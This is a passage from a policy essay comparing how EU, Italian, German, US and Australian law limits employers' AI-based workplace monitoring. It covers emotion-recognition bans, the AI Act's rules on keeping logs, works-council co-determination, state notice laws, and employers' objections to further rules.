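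Regulators could already act against such systems under the GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer-service calls. The bank used the results to decide which customers to call back and to check the quality of its staff's work. The GDPR required the authority to weigh the bank's interests and examine its safeguards. The AI Act's ban makes much of that analysis unnecessary for employees, but it does not protect customers.

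### Records that the AI Act demands

The AI Act also requires some employers to keep data. It classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to evaluate their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Such a system must automatically record events while it runs. The employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

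These records can protect the people they describe. Suppose an AI system ranks warehouse staff for overtime, and in July an employee suspects that it has been passing her over since she announced her pregnancy in March. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, nobody can check the decisions made in spring. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague. Without a record of why it failed, the driver can't show that the machine was at fault.

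But the same log could show a manager how the employee's ranking fell month by month. The French courts had objected when Amazon kept detailed scanner data for just 31 days, and six months is almost six times as long. The requirements conflict less than they seem to, because a log of a system's decisions does not have to contain everything the system observed. In the overtime example, the company could keep the date, the software version, the few weekly figures used in the ranking, and the result, and delete the individual scans. The remaining data should be enough to detect discrimination, though an investigator who suspected that the weekly figures were wrong would not have the original scans to check.

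The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for these logs but does not limit their use to oversight. The GDPR's purpose limitation determines whether a manager may use them for an annual review. A clearer rule would keep the logs separate from personnel files and allow access only for audits, faults and complaints.

Most employers do not have to follow the logging rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The same delay affects the duties to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight, which Pape (2026) singles out in *Towards a quality jobs act*. Ståhl and Romani, writing from a trade-union perspective, add that the Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to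 put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. The emotion ban stayed in force, so EU law forbids the most intrusive AI monitoring but does not yet require the records that would help someone challenge other monitoring.

### Bargaining over monitoring in Italy and Germany

Italy and Germany have limited monitoring for decades by giving employees' representatives a say in it. Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute, passed in 1970, banned equipment whose purpose was to monitor workers from a distance. If equipment was needed for another reason but could also monitor workers, the employer had to reach an agreement with the union representatives or get permission from the labour inspectorate. An employee's individual consent cannot replace either.

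A 2015 reform kept this procedure for equipment that serves production, safety or the protection of property, but exempted the tools employees use to do their work and devices that record entry and attendance. It also allowed employers to use lawfully collected data for any purpose connected with the employment relationship, including discipline, as long as employers comply with privacy law and tell employees how the tools work and how checks are carried out. In Italy, the badge readers in the hypothetical laboratory would need no agreement if they only recorded entry and attendance, but the company would have to tell employees about the attendance check. The reform therefore made some secondary uses easier to introduce, but employees are more likely to know about them.

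The exemption for work tools has limits. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority advised employers that logs of staff email, such as senders, recipients and times, should normally be kept for no more than 21 days. Keeping them longer generally requires an agreement or permission under Article 4.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, a body that represents them within the company. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the court applied the rule to an attendance list in Microsoft Excel. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

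This interpretation is unusually well suited to limiting scope creep because it does not depend on the stated purpose. A German employer who installed the bank's black box could not have avoided the works council by calling it a check on the computer. The council can also demand written limits on recipients, reports and retention, and reopen talks when the employer wants a new use. However, many employees have no works council. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court also considered a company that let its staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own accounts. It held that the council had no say over monitoring because the employer could not see what staff typed. This leaves a gap for AI tools, since OpenAI could still keep the conversations.

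Even a good agreement on data use has to be enforced. A German employer agreed with its works council on which staff data it could use to test Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, then transferred more, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee sued, and in May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 for losing control of his data. The judgment confirms that a company can be liable for transferring more data than agreed, but €200 would hardly deter a large employer unless many employees claimed it.

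Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to allow for bargaining over the design of such systems, since workers have little influence if they only hear about a system shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms in a country where works councils are well established are weak evidence for the rest of Europe, but the result counts against the view that consultation must slow companies down.

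### Notice and access in the United States and Australia

The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring, so protection depends on the state. California's privacy law has covered the employees of larger companies since 2023 and lets them ask what data their employer holds. From 1 January 2027, the state's rules on automated decisions will require these companies to notify people before using technology without meaningful human involvement to make significant decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal. In some cases people will be able to opt out. Companies must also assess the risks before they use systematic observation to draw automated conclusions about someone's performance at work.

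Unlike Article 7, these rules make employers explain their systems but do not forbid collecting particular kinds of data. California legislators have considered going further. A 2025 bill, AB 1221, would have restricted workplace tools that recognise faces or emotions, but it did not pass that year. SB 7 would have required human review of dismissals and discipline based mainly on software output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would apply to harmless tools. Its sponsor introduced a similar bill, SB 947, in 2026.

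A more specific law in California has, since 2022, required large warehouse operators to give staff written descriptions of their quotas and, on request, records of their own work speed. In June 2024 the state's labour commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to provide the descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas, and appealed. The law lets employees see the figures that managers use against them, but it does not require employers to collect less data.

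Illinois comes closest to restricting collection. Its biometric privacy law requires companies to get written consent before they take a fingerprint or face scan, and lets people sue if they don't. Truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints at rail yards won a $228 million jury verdict against the railway BNSF in 2022. The judge later threw out the damages, and the company settled for $75 million. The law gave companies a strong reason to ask for consent, but a driver who must scan a finger to pick up a load has little freedom to refuse.

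Australia's federal Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' records about their own employees, leaving much of the regulation to the states. New South Wales has required employers since 2005 to give 14 days' notice of surveillance, and it restricts surveillance of employees who are not at work. In February 2026 its parliament amended workplace safety law to cover digital systems that assign or monitor work. Employers must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that these systems do not endanger health through excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive surveillance. Union officials investigating a suspected breach can ask to inspect the system. In 2025 a parliamentary inquiry in Victoria proposed a stricter rule that would require employers to show that surveillance was reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

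The safety approach has an advantage over data protection law because it can apply to a target that exhausts people even if all the data behind it were collected lawfully. It may do little about data that don't harm anyone's health until a manager finds another use for them.

### Employers' objections

BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work and argues that more rules would raise costs and widen the productivity gap with other regions. It calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and too specific to one type of company to serve as a model. Bitkom, the German digital association, also wants the EU to streamline existing rules first (*Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

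Employers may still lack a clear answer under the ten laws, though the complaint about complexity is fair. Pape notes that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation on when an employer may monitor staff, and Amazon's dispute with the French regulator took years to settle. A short list of forbidden data could spare other employers this uncertainty, and data that a company never collects cost nothing to store or protect. The cost of a ban would fall mainly on small firms whose off-the-shelf software collects forbidden data by default, which is a good reason to put duties on software vendors too. The Oxford policy blueprint *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) also recommends a ban on certain forms of monitoring first, followed by annual impact assessments and stronger consultation.

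Vague definitions are a more serious difficulty. The United Kingdom consulted in 2026 on workplace monitoring technology, with examples ranging from location tracking to software that scores performance. The law firm Littler doubts that the government can write a definition that stays useful as technology changes, and says the AI Act has already had this problem. A definition broad enough to cover future tools may also cover a shared calendar, while a narrower one may miss new ways to infer someone's mood. Article 7 partly avoids this by naming the data rather than the device, but it does not define a "private conversation", so a courier's message to a colleague about a blocked road could count as private or as part of the job.

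Legislators would have to reconcile Article 7 with security needs before extending it to offices. Companies need to record log-ins at all hours because a thief may use a stolen password at night. Parliament's proposed ban on processing off-duty data could make those records unlawful, since the log-in would appear under the name of an off-duty employee. The law could instead let security staff keep the records for a fixed period and forbid managers to use them to see who works late. The union inspections in New South Wales raise a similar problem, as business groups objected that officials might see confidential information. A test account with invented staff and customers would let inspectors see how the software sets targets, but not whether managers had used real people's data in ways the company never announced.
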